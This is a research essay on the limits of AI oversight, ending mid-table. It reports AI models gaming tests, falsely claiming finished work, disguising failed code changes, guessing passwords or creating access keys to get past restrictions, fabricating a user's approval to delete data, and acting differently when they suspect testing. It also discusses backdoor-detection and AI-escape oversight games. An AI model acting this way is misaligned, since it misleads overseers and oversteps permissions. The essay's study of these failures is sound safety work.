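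They then tested four games that resemble oversight: a debate with a judge, spotting a hidden backdoor in code, a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company, and the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer. The effect of general ability on performance differed greatly between games. In debate, more capable judges performed better, but more capable debaters did not. In the backdoor game, the attackers gained more from general ability than the overseers did.

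The researchers used these slopes to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and they chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses wins half the time.

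These are rough extrapolations from simplified games, and the models were only playing the part of a deceptive AI. The backdoors were often obvious to people. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no harder for overseers to spot. The honest errors in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did become harder to catch as models improved, but that may not be true of every kind of error.

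If real oversight has a floor, an average over tasks could hide it. Suppose an overseer can judge 90% of an AI's errors and catches 95% of those, but is at the floor on the other 10% and catches only 10% of them. Its overall catch rate is 86.5%. A more capable overseer catches 99% of the first group but is still at the floor on the second. The overall rate rises to 90.1%, while the share of missed errors that come from the floor rises from 67% to 91%. Someone who plotted only the average against general ability might expect the floor to rise too.

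The four oversight games did not clearly show a floor, and the success estimates assume that the sloping part of each curve continues. Stronger evidence for a floor comes from the hard problems in Zhou and colleagues' study, where checkers that were better at solving problems were hardly any better at judging solutions. A floor need not be permanent, because the same curve predicts that an overseer's catch rate on those tasks will start to rise, possibly quite fast, once its ability passes the threshold.

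### Mistakes that models share

A checker that solves each problem itself will catch a wrong answer only if its own answer is different. Zhou and colleagues point out that on questions with three options, a checker that always picks a wrong option will match the AI's wrong answer, and accept it, half the time. With more possible answers, random errors would rarely match, but models don't err at random, so an overseer's catch rate depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

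Counting how often two models agree is a poor test of this, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. A standard measure, called error consistency, counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong:

> error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

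Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they are instead both wrong on 4%, they agree on 88%, and error consistency is 0.33. Even this seemingly low value means that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 40% of the time, rather than 10%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, improved this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. They found that the mistakes of popular models become more similar as the models become more capable.

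They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, graded with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If each model's accuracy was about the same in both versions, the judge must have accepted at least half of the small Qwen model's wrong answers, but possibly only a third of the Llama model's. Across nine judges, the link between similarity and scores remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged.

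Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing randomly among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and used different designs.

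Both studies measure agreement in a way that keeps accuracy alone from raising it, but neither measure separates shared blind spots from questions that are hard for every model. Goel and colleagues calculate chance agreement as if independent models' mistakes were spread evenly over the questions. But if some questions are harder for every model, even independent models will fail together more often than that, as Eckhardt and Lee proved for software. When agreement is measured only on questions both models got wrong, it could rise with accuracy because the set of questions changes. Two accurate models are rarely both wrong, and the few questions left may be unusually misleading or have faulty answer keys.

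A developer estimating how many errors will get past an AI overseer hardly needs to know why the overseer and the model it checks make the same mistakes, provided the answer keys are right. The reason matters a great deal, though, when choosing a second overseer. A person or a very different model might catch an error that the two models share because they learned from similar data, but would help much less with a question that is hard for everyone.

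Work from 2026 confirms that AI judges share many mistakes, though the labels are again in doubt. On the 2,332 items where JEV was completely certain, it and GPT-6 were each wrong about 50 times, and they were both right or both wrong on all but two items. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about one item. But most of JEV's confident errors were on HaluEval, the benchmark with many faulty labels, so a large share of those 50 may be mistakes in the answer key. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Neither comparison tests whether shared mistakes become more common as models improve, so the evidence for that trend still comes mainly from the 2025 studies.

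Asking one model several times helps little if it repeats its mistakes. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts by one model to check a proof, the vote was hardly better than a single attempt. Letting the same model think for longer raised its score from 60 to 71. The researchers suggest that checking a proof requires working through the steps in order, and that many rushed attempts can't replace this. One would also expect this result from a panel of overseers with the same weaknesses.

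Using a model from a different company may help more, but this isn't guaranteed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of faulty steps when checking Gemini's proofs. Gemini's result is what one would expect if models overlook their own mistakes, but GPT-5 did better on its own proofs than on Gemini's. A developer choosing an overseer would therefore need to measure what share of errors it catches in the work of the particular AI it will check.

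## What models trained under oversight still get wrong

Training an AI on an overseer's verdicts can change the kinds of errors it makes, whereas checking its finished work does not. The AI may learn to do the task properly or to fail in ways the overseer doesn't notice, since both earn approval. Training can therefore change an overseer's catch rate after it has been measured.

Suppose an AI does 1,000 tasks and makes 100 errors that are easy to see and 100 that are hard to see. The overseer catches 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones, and someone corrects every error caught. The developer then trains the AI on the overseer's verdicts, and each kind of error becomes rarer in proportion to how often the overseer catches it. In the last column, the AI still can't do 40 of the tasks it used to fail visibly, but it has learned to make those failures look like successes.

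| | Before training | After training | After training, with 40 failures disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden errors | 100 | 90 | 130 |
| AI's accuracy before checking | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Work the overseer approves | 90% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Errors left after checking | 100 | 82 | 118 |

In the last column, the AI is more accurate than before training and the overseer approves more of its work, yet more errors get through. The overseer's catch rate has fallen from 50% to 16%, although it is as good as before at spotting each kind of error. With these numbers, more errors get through after training if it turns more than 20 of the 90 visible failures it removes into hidden ones. How many it hides depends on how hard the task is to do properly, how hard a failure is to hide, and what habits the AI carries over from other tasks.

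### The argument about approval

Bowkis and colleagues make the fullest case that such errors could be catastrophic. They consider a developer who uses AI agents to research how to make the next generation of AI safe. The research ends in an estimate of how likely it is that the new model is scheming, and the developer releases the model if the estimate is low enough. The estimate could be badly wrong even though the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

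Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People are good at deciding whether a photo contains a bus, even without precise criteria, but they are much less reliable at deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Safety research depends on judgements like this because nobody can safely test a powerful model by putting it in a position to do serious harm. Researchers have to use indirect tests and decide how much they can conclude from the results.

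If people train an agent on flawed judgements, it will learn to produce work that contains the flaws they overlook. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises an agent's work for approval more strongly. They also expect agents to make mistakes that reviewers don't look for, because no person would make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, or arguments that people can't follow.

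In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then relativity theory led them to abandon the idea. But a mistaken belief that a powerful AI is safe might be discovered only after the developer has released the AI.

The final estimate can be too confident even if every study is sound, because studies that rely on the same theory of how models behave aren't independent evidence.

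The paper contains no experiments. The claim that approval-based training leaves errors in the overseer's blind spots is hard to dispute, since training can't directly penalise what the overseer doesn't see. It is an open empirical question whether models trained this way make more of these errors than human researchers would. Unfamiliar mistakes could even be easier to notice. For example, an overseer would probably notice a file called "scheming_test.py". Bowkis and colleagues say that many of the errors current models make on complex research are fairly easy to catch, but they worry about later models on harder tasks.

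### Training against a flawed judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested part of this argument in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a standard way to train models on people's approval. The researchers used it on models that answered questions about long stories or wrote programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output.

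Training made the outputs more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 points on the programs. So training can make errors harder to spot even when nobody intends it to. But the models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators were short of time. The training signal was only a stand-in for careful human judgement, and a better signal might have produced better answers.

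OpenAI later ran a similar experiment with a weak AI judge instead of people. According to a summary by the marketing site Winsome Marketing, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. The experiment was part of a project that trained models to report when they had broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025).

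The same weak judge graded these confessions, but they became more accurate as the main answers got worse. Admitting the exploit was apparently the easiest way to earn the reward for confessing. When a confession omitted a problem, the model had usually misinterpreted its instructions or hadn't detected its mistake. If that holds more widely, confessions could expose many disguised failures, and most remaining errors would be ones the model hadn't detected.

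*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied where errors appear when a weak supervisor competes with another influence. A weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was less harmful, and a stronger model learned from 4,000 of its verdicts. In some runs, the stronger model also had a conflicting incentive, either a direct reward for harmful choices or extra training on helpfulness.

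The researchers then took the test items that the strong model got right without the conflict but wrong with it, and calculated the share that the strong model could judge confidently and the weak model couldn't. They called this share the deception score. In the first round of tests, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the weakest model. Scores rose as the gap between the two models grew.

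"Deception" is probably too strong a word for this. A weak supervisor's judgments on items outside its knowledge are close to guesses, so they push the strong model only weakly towards the right answer. A competing incentive would change the strong model's answers on those items first, even if the strong model had no information about the limits of its supervisor's knowledge. The score also tends to rise as the strong model improves, because more items fall within its knowledge but outside the supervisor's. The researchers checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the number of such items, most clearly when the conflicting reward was direct.

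Whatever their cause, the new errors are a problem for an overseer because many are on items the supervisor can't judge. Yang and colleagues tried training only on verdicts that were correct and confident, which didn't help. Having the weak model train an intermediate one, which then trained the strong one, helped somewhat. Their models ranged from GPT-2 to LLaMA-3-70B and only chose between pairs of replies, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a current AI agent.

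### Learning from easy tasks

The main evidence against the pessimistic view is that models often do well on hard tasks after training only on easy ones. If that is reliable, people don't need to judge the hard tasks at all. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They measured how much of the benefit of training on hard questions a model could get from easy ones:

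> share of the gap recovered = (score after easy training − score without training) ÷ (score after hard training − score without training)

If a model scores 50% on hard questions without training, 70% after training on hard questions and 66% after training on easy ones, the easy questions have produced 80% of the improvement that the hard ones did. Hase and colleagues usually found a figure between 70% and 100%. Easy questions could even be better training data when many of the hard questions were mislabeled.

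The skill of checking can also carry over to harder problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to evaluate solutions to the easier problems in a set of competition mathematics problems. The model then helped choose among solutions to the harder problems and train other models to solve them. Developers could therefore train an AI checker on problems where people know the answers and use it on problems where they don't.

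A likely explanation is that a large model already has much of the knowledge it needs, and training mainly teaches it to use that knowledge in its answers. That also fits *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model. When the training method also reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it had clearly not just copied its supervisor's mistakes.

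These tests also need an answer key. A college physics question is hard for a child, but an expert can check the answer, and the textbooks a model learned from probably explain the method. Bowkis and colleagues worry instead about tasks on which experts make systematic mistakes.

Easy tasks also can't show whether a model has learned to be right or to satisfy a checker, because on easy tasks a checker accepts only right answers. The two kinds of model would behave differently on hard tasks. The experiments by Hase and Sun suggest that models trained on known answers often learn to be right. They are less reassuring about long projects in which a model is rewarded for work that merely looks finished.

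In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor, and scored them on the share of the gap recovered. Any flaw in this measure would affect every method the agents chose with it. The measure is also an average, so a method could recover 90% of the gap and still bring no improvement on the questions where the supervisor is most misleading. Researchers have to test a method on tasks and models that the agents didn't use in their search to know whether its gain is real.

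Bad habits can also spread from one task to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a fault in the tasks used to train the model to use a computer. Some tasks opened with a login screen but gave no password, so the model earned rewards by guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys. Staff noticed this by reading training records, because automated monitors often couldn't tell what counted as cheating in such complicated tasks.

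Anthropic then tested its models on computer tasks that hadn't shown the fault. Every model guessed passwords on every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the restrictions about 20% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread, and removed the faulty tasks from later training. Since all the models behaved this way, a comparison with a model that had never seen the faulty tasks would make the conclusion much firmer. But the case shows an overseer rewarding potentially serious misbehaviour while the model appears to be doing its job.

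### Tasks that can't be done honestly

To measure how often a model disguises failure, developers can give it a coding task that is impossible to complete as instructed. Any solution that passes the tests must be a cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model was more honest.

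Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 also gives the rate of cheating when the instructions told each model not to do it.

| Model | No special instructions | Told not to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 attempts for each, so small differences mean little. The fall for Opus 4.7 is large enough to take seriously, and suggests that the model could often tell cheating from honest work but cheated by default anyway. An overseer can remove much of this behaviour with a sentence of instructions, but has to know which kinds of cheating to rule out.

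These rates apply to cases where honest success is impossible, so they don't mean that 45% of the model's ordinary work is fraudulent. Such cases are rare in everyday use but more common when people give an AI work at the limit of its ability. In the calculation at the start of this section, the rates would correspond to the share of failures that the AI tries to disguise, not to its overall error rate. They also don't measure how often the disguises would fool anyone, because the testers knew in advance that any success was false.

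Later models did better on related measures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to Anthropic's June report, puts the new model's rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had finished a task, and that it had one of the lowest rates of successful cheating during training of any recent model. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless.

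Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes these improvements harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal states during safety audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence something it did, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic didn't say how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured error rates would be too low.

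### Large tasks that are hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that these problems are worst where they are hardest to measure. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes months of work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on long autonomous research projects. The models stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary programming, and on tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

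Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code so that its operations could run at the same time and stop partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, so passing them was a sign that the conversion had failed. The model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

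Greenblatt often had a second AI review the first one's work, which helped, but the reviewers accepted too much of what the first AI wrote. They did better when told what to look for, though some still accepted write-ups that concealed the exact kind of cheating named in their instructions. Models may also favour one another, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

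Greenblatt noticed that reviewers' scores could be poorly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better than honest ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who runs several attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose two out of ten attempts cheat, the reviewer independently catches each cheat half the time, and any cheat that goes undetected gets the top score. The winning attempt is then a cheat 75% of the time, although only a fifth of the attempts cheated. Selecting work by approval can therefore concentrate hidden errors even without further training.

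Critics replied that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked and don't take strategic steps to conceal them. Greenblatt agreed with the first point and mostly with the second. When he asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. He suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed, and doesn't think they were pursuing a hidden plan. Many of the errors he describes are therefore hard to notice unless someone asks the model about them directly.

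He also acknowledged that his use of the models was unusual and probably made the problems more common. The Redwood Research essay reports experiences rather than counts, and the tasks where he saw the worst behaviour tended to be at once difficult, long and hard to check, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most. A difficult task that a program can check completely would give a model much less room to disguise poor work than an easier task whose output nobody has time to read.

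Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the specific behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Anthropic's later reports fit that forecast. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. He also expected problems to appear near the limit of what each model can do. Results on a fixed set of test tasks would therefore improve as models got better, even if the problem had only moved to harder work.

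The available audits are weakest in the same area. Anthropic says its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several AI agents working together, so it is unclear whether newer models still behave as Greenblatt described. If they do, safety research would suffer more than most work, because much of it is hard to check and a mistake could lead a developer to trust a dangerous model. Difficulty and severity therefore seem likely to go together in this one field.

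### Rare but serious misbehaviour

Serious misbehaviour can also be rare enough to escape an audit. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it made up a quotation from the user granting it. It apparently did this to free computing power for the user's experiment. An overseer who saw only the approval record would have found nothing wrong.

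A rate of 0.01% still means up to 100 cases in a million outputs, and the monitor counts only the cases it detects. Some behaviour is so rare that, in Anthropic's view, no feasible number of investigations could measure it well. If 30,000 audits found no instance of a catastrophic action, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. A widely used model might carry out 10,000 tasks within minutes. These errors aren't necessarily hard to recognise, but they are so rare that checks may miss them.

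### Errors on easy tasks

Difficulty only partly predicts where errors remain. In the *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but users couldn't simply trust even the strongest models at any level of difficulty. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer correctly. Larger models with more training on human feedback more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers frequently missed the mistakes.

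Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on simple questions. The finding still matters for how overseers divide their time. If an AI makes errors on 0.5% of 9,000 easy tasks and 20% of 100 hard ones, it makes 45 easy-task errors and 20 hard-task errors. An overseer who checked only the hard tasks would miss over two-thirds of the errors. Checking only those tasks may be the right choice if they are also the high-stakes ones, but a wrong dose in a routine prescription can do as much damage as a wrong diagnosis in a difficult case.

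### Whether the model makes the same mistake twice

An overseer can sometimes find an error by asking the model to do the task again. This works if errors are random, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose two models each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly. The consistent model always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, while the erratic model has a 20% chance of error on every question. A second answer contradicts 80% of the erratic model's errors and none of the consistent model's. Taking the majority of five answers cuts the erratic model's error rate from 20% to about 6% but leaves the consistent model's at 20%.

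Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random in this sense. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

> error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The erratic model's error of 0.2 on each question is made up of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so 80% of it is random, compared with none of the consistent model's error. The researchers mostly used a related formula based on probabilities, but found similar patterns with the squared-error version.

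The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Random error made up a larger share of the total error on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. That share was also larger for longer attempts at the same question, even though long and short attempts were about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

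As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as random or became more so. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on hard questions as noisy. They also sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned, which may have picked out questions that model was uncertain about. The trend on easy questions could partly come from faulty answer keys, since a good model's correct answers will consistently be counted as errors where the key is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier review led by Gema, estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in this test contain errors.

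If the pattern is real, asking the model again would help most on hard tasks, the opposite of what we would expect from many oversight methods. But it would not remove consistent errors, such as Sonnet 4.6's repeated approval of unsafe household tasks. Even if most of a model's errors on hard tasks are random, those that remain after several attempts will mostly be systematic.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their method needs a known right answer, so they couldn't apply it to the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Training on a flawed judge's approval would probably also produce consistent errors, because it rewards the same mistake every time. The reported cheating rates don't show whether the cheating is consistent. A model that cheats 45% of the time might always cheat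 on the same 45% of tasks, or it might cheat unpredictably across all of them.

Randomness helps an overseer only if they can compare several attempts before anyone acts on one. A developer can ask for five versions of a proposed code change and check where they differ. But if an agent has direct access to a company's database, one erratic attempt can delete the records before anyone can compare it with another.

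## What remained after checking improved in medicine, software and driving

Most of the experiments described so far counted errors without recording how much harm each one would do. Medicine, software and road safety have longer records of what happens when checks miss an error, and some of those records include severity.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening is the most direct test. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European programmes, but they still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that these cancers are associated with more aggressive tumours and higher death rates than cancers found at screening.

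In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either in the standard way or with help from AI. In the AI-assisted group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the image themselves before turning on the marks.

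With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms, and they did 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the number of interval cancers in each group after two years of follow-up. The table combines figures from the two papers. "Aggressive" here means any invasive subtype other than luminal A, which generally has a better outlook.

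| | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Large (generally over 20 mm) | 44 (13%) | 48 (18%) |
| Aggressive | 98 (29%) | 77 (29%) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Large (generally over 20 mm) | 38 (46%) | 48 (52%) |
| Aggressive | 43 (52%) | 59 (63%) |

In both groups, the interval cancers were much worse than the cancers found at screening. But with AI, the interval cancers were somewhat less likely to be large or aggressive.

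If every interval cancer counts as a miss, radiologists missed 43% of the known aggressive cancers without AI and 30% with it. For all other cancers, the miss rate fell only from 16% to 14%. Radiologists missed aggressive cancers more often than other cancers in both groups, so the covariance between severity and miss rate was positive, but the gap was smaller with AI.

The trial was too small to establish this. The 12% fall in interval cancers is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, because the researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading wasn't much worse than standard reading. Gommers and colleagues report the counts of large and aggressive cancers only descriptively. A rough calculation for the aggressive ones gives a range from a 51% fall to an 8% rise. The result is good evidence against a large shift towards severe misses, but only weak evidence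 of a shift away from them.

The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of errors, because some grow quickly after a mammogram that was clear. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier image. The count also leaves out some missed cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the rest were probably cancers that would have stayed unnoticed for at least two years without AI, and perhaps for life.

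This makes the usual catch rate for standard reading too high. Radiologists caught 74% of the 355 known cancers, but if the group really had 420, they caught only 62%. Nearly all the extra cancers in the AI group were less aggressive kinds, so the hidden misses were probably milder than the known ones. An AI developer who counts only the errors that later cause trouble would similarly overestimate the catch rate.

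Hard cases improved about as much as the rest. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, and *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the catch rate in extremely dense breasts rose from 60% to 71% with AI. That cut the miss rate by 28%, compared with 26% for all women, so these cases would make up about the same share of misses as before. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram, may be an exception. Radiologists found 31 of these cancers with AI and 40 without, although the difference could easily be chance.

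Other screening research gives mixed results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammogram-reading AI. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), about the same as before. The upgrade mainly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding, as the difficulty claim predicts. But the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes an algorithm that located nearly a third of interval cancers on earlier scans. The ones it found tended to be larger and were more likely to have reached the lymph nodes, which supports the view that severe errors are easier to notice.

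MASAI resembles AI oversight in that the overseer improved while the thing being checked stayed the same. The radiologists were also willing to overrule the software, recalling only 39% of the women whose mammograms it had placed in roughly the highest-risk 1%. But most of them were experienced specialists who could judge a mammogram unaided, whereas scalable oversight is for people who can't judge the work on their own. Tumours also don't adapt to what radiologists overlook, as an AI might adapt to its overseers.

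### Clinicians and language models

Hospitals increasingly use language models as a second opinion on diagnoses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that this reduces errors only to the extent that the model and the clinician fail on different cases. It proposes that each hospital test this before adopting a model. Clinicians would first record their diagnosis, the model would then receive the same information, and assessors would count the cases where one, both or neither was wrong.

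Nobody seems to have published such a count from a hospital's own cases, so Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with invented figures. Out of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about seven, roughly half as many.

The model could still help a great deal. In this example it is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, so only 15 errors would remain if someone resolved every disagreement correctly. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject any model that shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with the clinician as independence predicts. That rule looks too strict by itself, because it would reject this model and could leave all 95 errors in place. The extra shared errors are a reason not to expect only the seven that independence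 predicts, and to assess separately how harmful the 15 are.

The overlap may also grow once clinicians and models work together. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis by Everett and colleagues of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Models can also mislead clinicians. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who received wrong advice from a model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. A second reader who has seen the first reader's answer is a much weaker check than one would expect from their separate error rates.

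Amoei and colleagues warn that a model could become more accurate on average while its errors move into the cases where clinicians also fail. This applies the difficulty claim to a pair of overseers, but they give no measured example. They also want a stricter limit on shared errors in cases that could cause serious harm, which would be hard to enforce. If such cases make up 1% of the total and both overseers fail on 1.5% of them, a hospital would need about 6,700 cases to expect one shared serious error.

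### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In his 1984 analysis of IBM software products, Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing faults before users ran into them came from a relatively small number that caused frequent problems. Users tended to find these early. Many of the others were extremely rare, including the third of known faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. A company learns about faults this rare because it has many customers. Across 10,000 machines, a 5,000-year fault will cause a failure about twice a year.

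Suppose a program has ten common faults that each cause one failure a year, and 1,000 rare faults that each cause one failure every 5,000 years. A machine running it will fail about 10.2 times a year. Fixing the ten common faults reduces this to one failure every five years, always from a rare fault. Failures fall by 98%, although 99% of the faults remain.

Adams's failure rates measure how often failures occur, not how much harm each one does, so we can't tell from them whether the remaining failures are worse. If all failures do equal harm, harm also falls by 98%. If a failure from a rare fault does 100 times as much harm as one from a common fault, harm falls by only a third.

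Rarity and severity may be linked for two reasons, though neither shows that rare faults are usually severe. First, code for emergencies runs rarely, and a failure there can turn a small problem into a large one. Second, people complain sooner about a common fault that destroys data than about one that misaligns a column, so the severe faults that survive for years will mostly be rare.

Adams also noted that fixes can introduce new errors. Once code had been in use for a long time, he thought a typical user was better off fixing most remaining defects only after they caused a problem. That is sensible when a failure loses an hour's work, but it would be terrible advice for a fault that could crash an aircraft. If 10,000 aircraft flew around the clock, one such fault would bring down two a year.

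As with this software, many users run copies of the same AI model, so a mistake that almost no individual user will ever see can still happen regularly. Rare faults are hard to detect when people find faults mainly by running into them, as Adams's users did, but an overseer who reads the AI's work may find a rare fault quite easily.

### Rare situations on the road

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, makes a similar argument about driving. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives the example of a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem that comes up.

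If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each will occur about ten times during testing, and with luck the developer will fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, testing will reveal only about 1% of them. After those are fixed, the car will meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. Koopman suspects that real roads are closer to the second case, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. He concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough, so the car also needs a way to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation.

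Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has now driven enough miles to compare its record with human driving. It publishes its crash rates by severity, along with estimated rates for human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. The counts below are derived from its figures for 271 million miles up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
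| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
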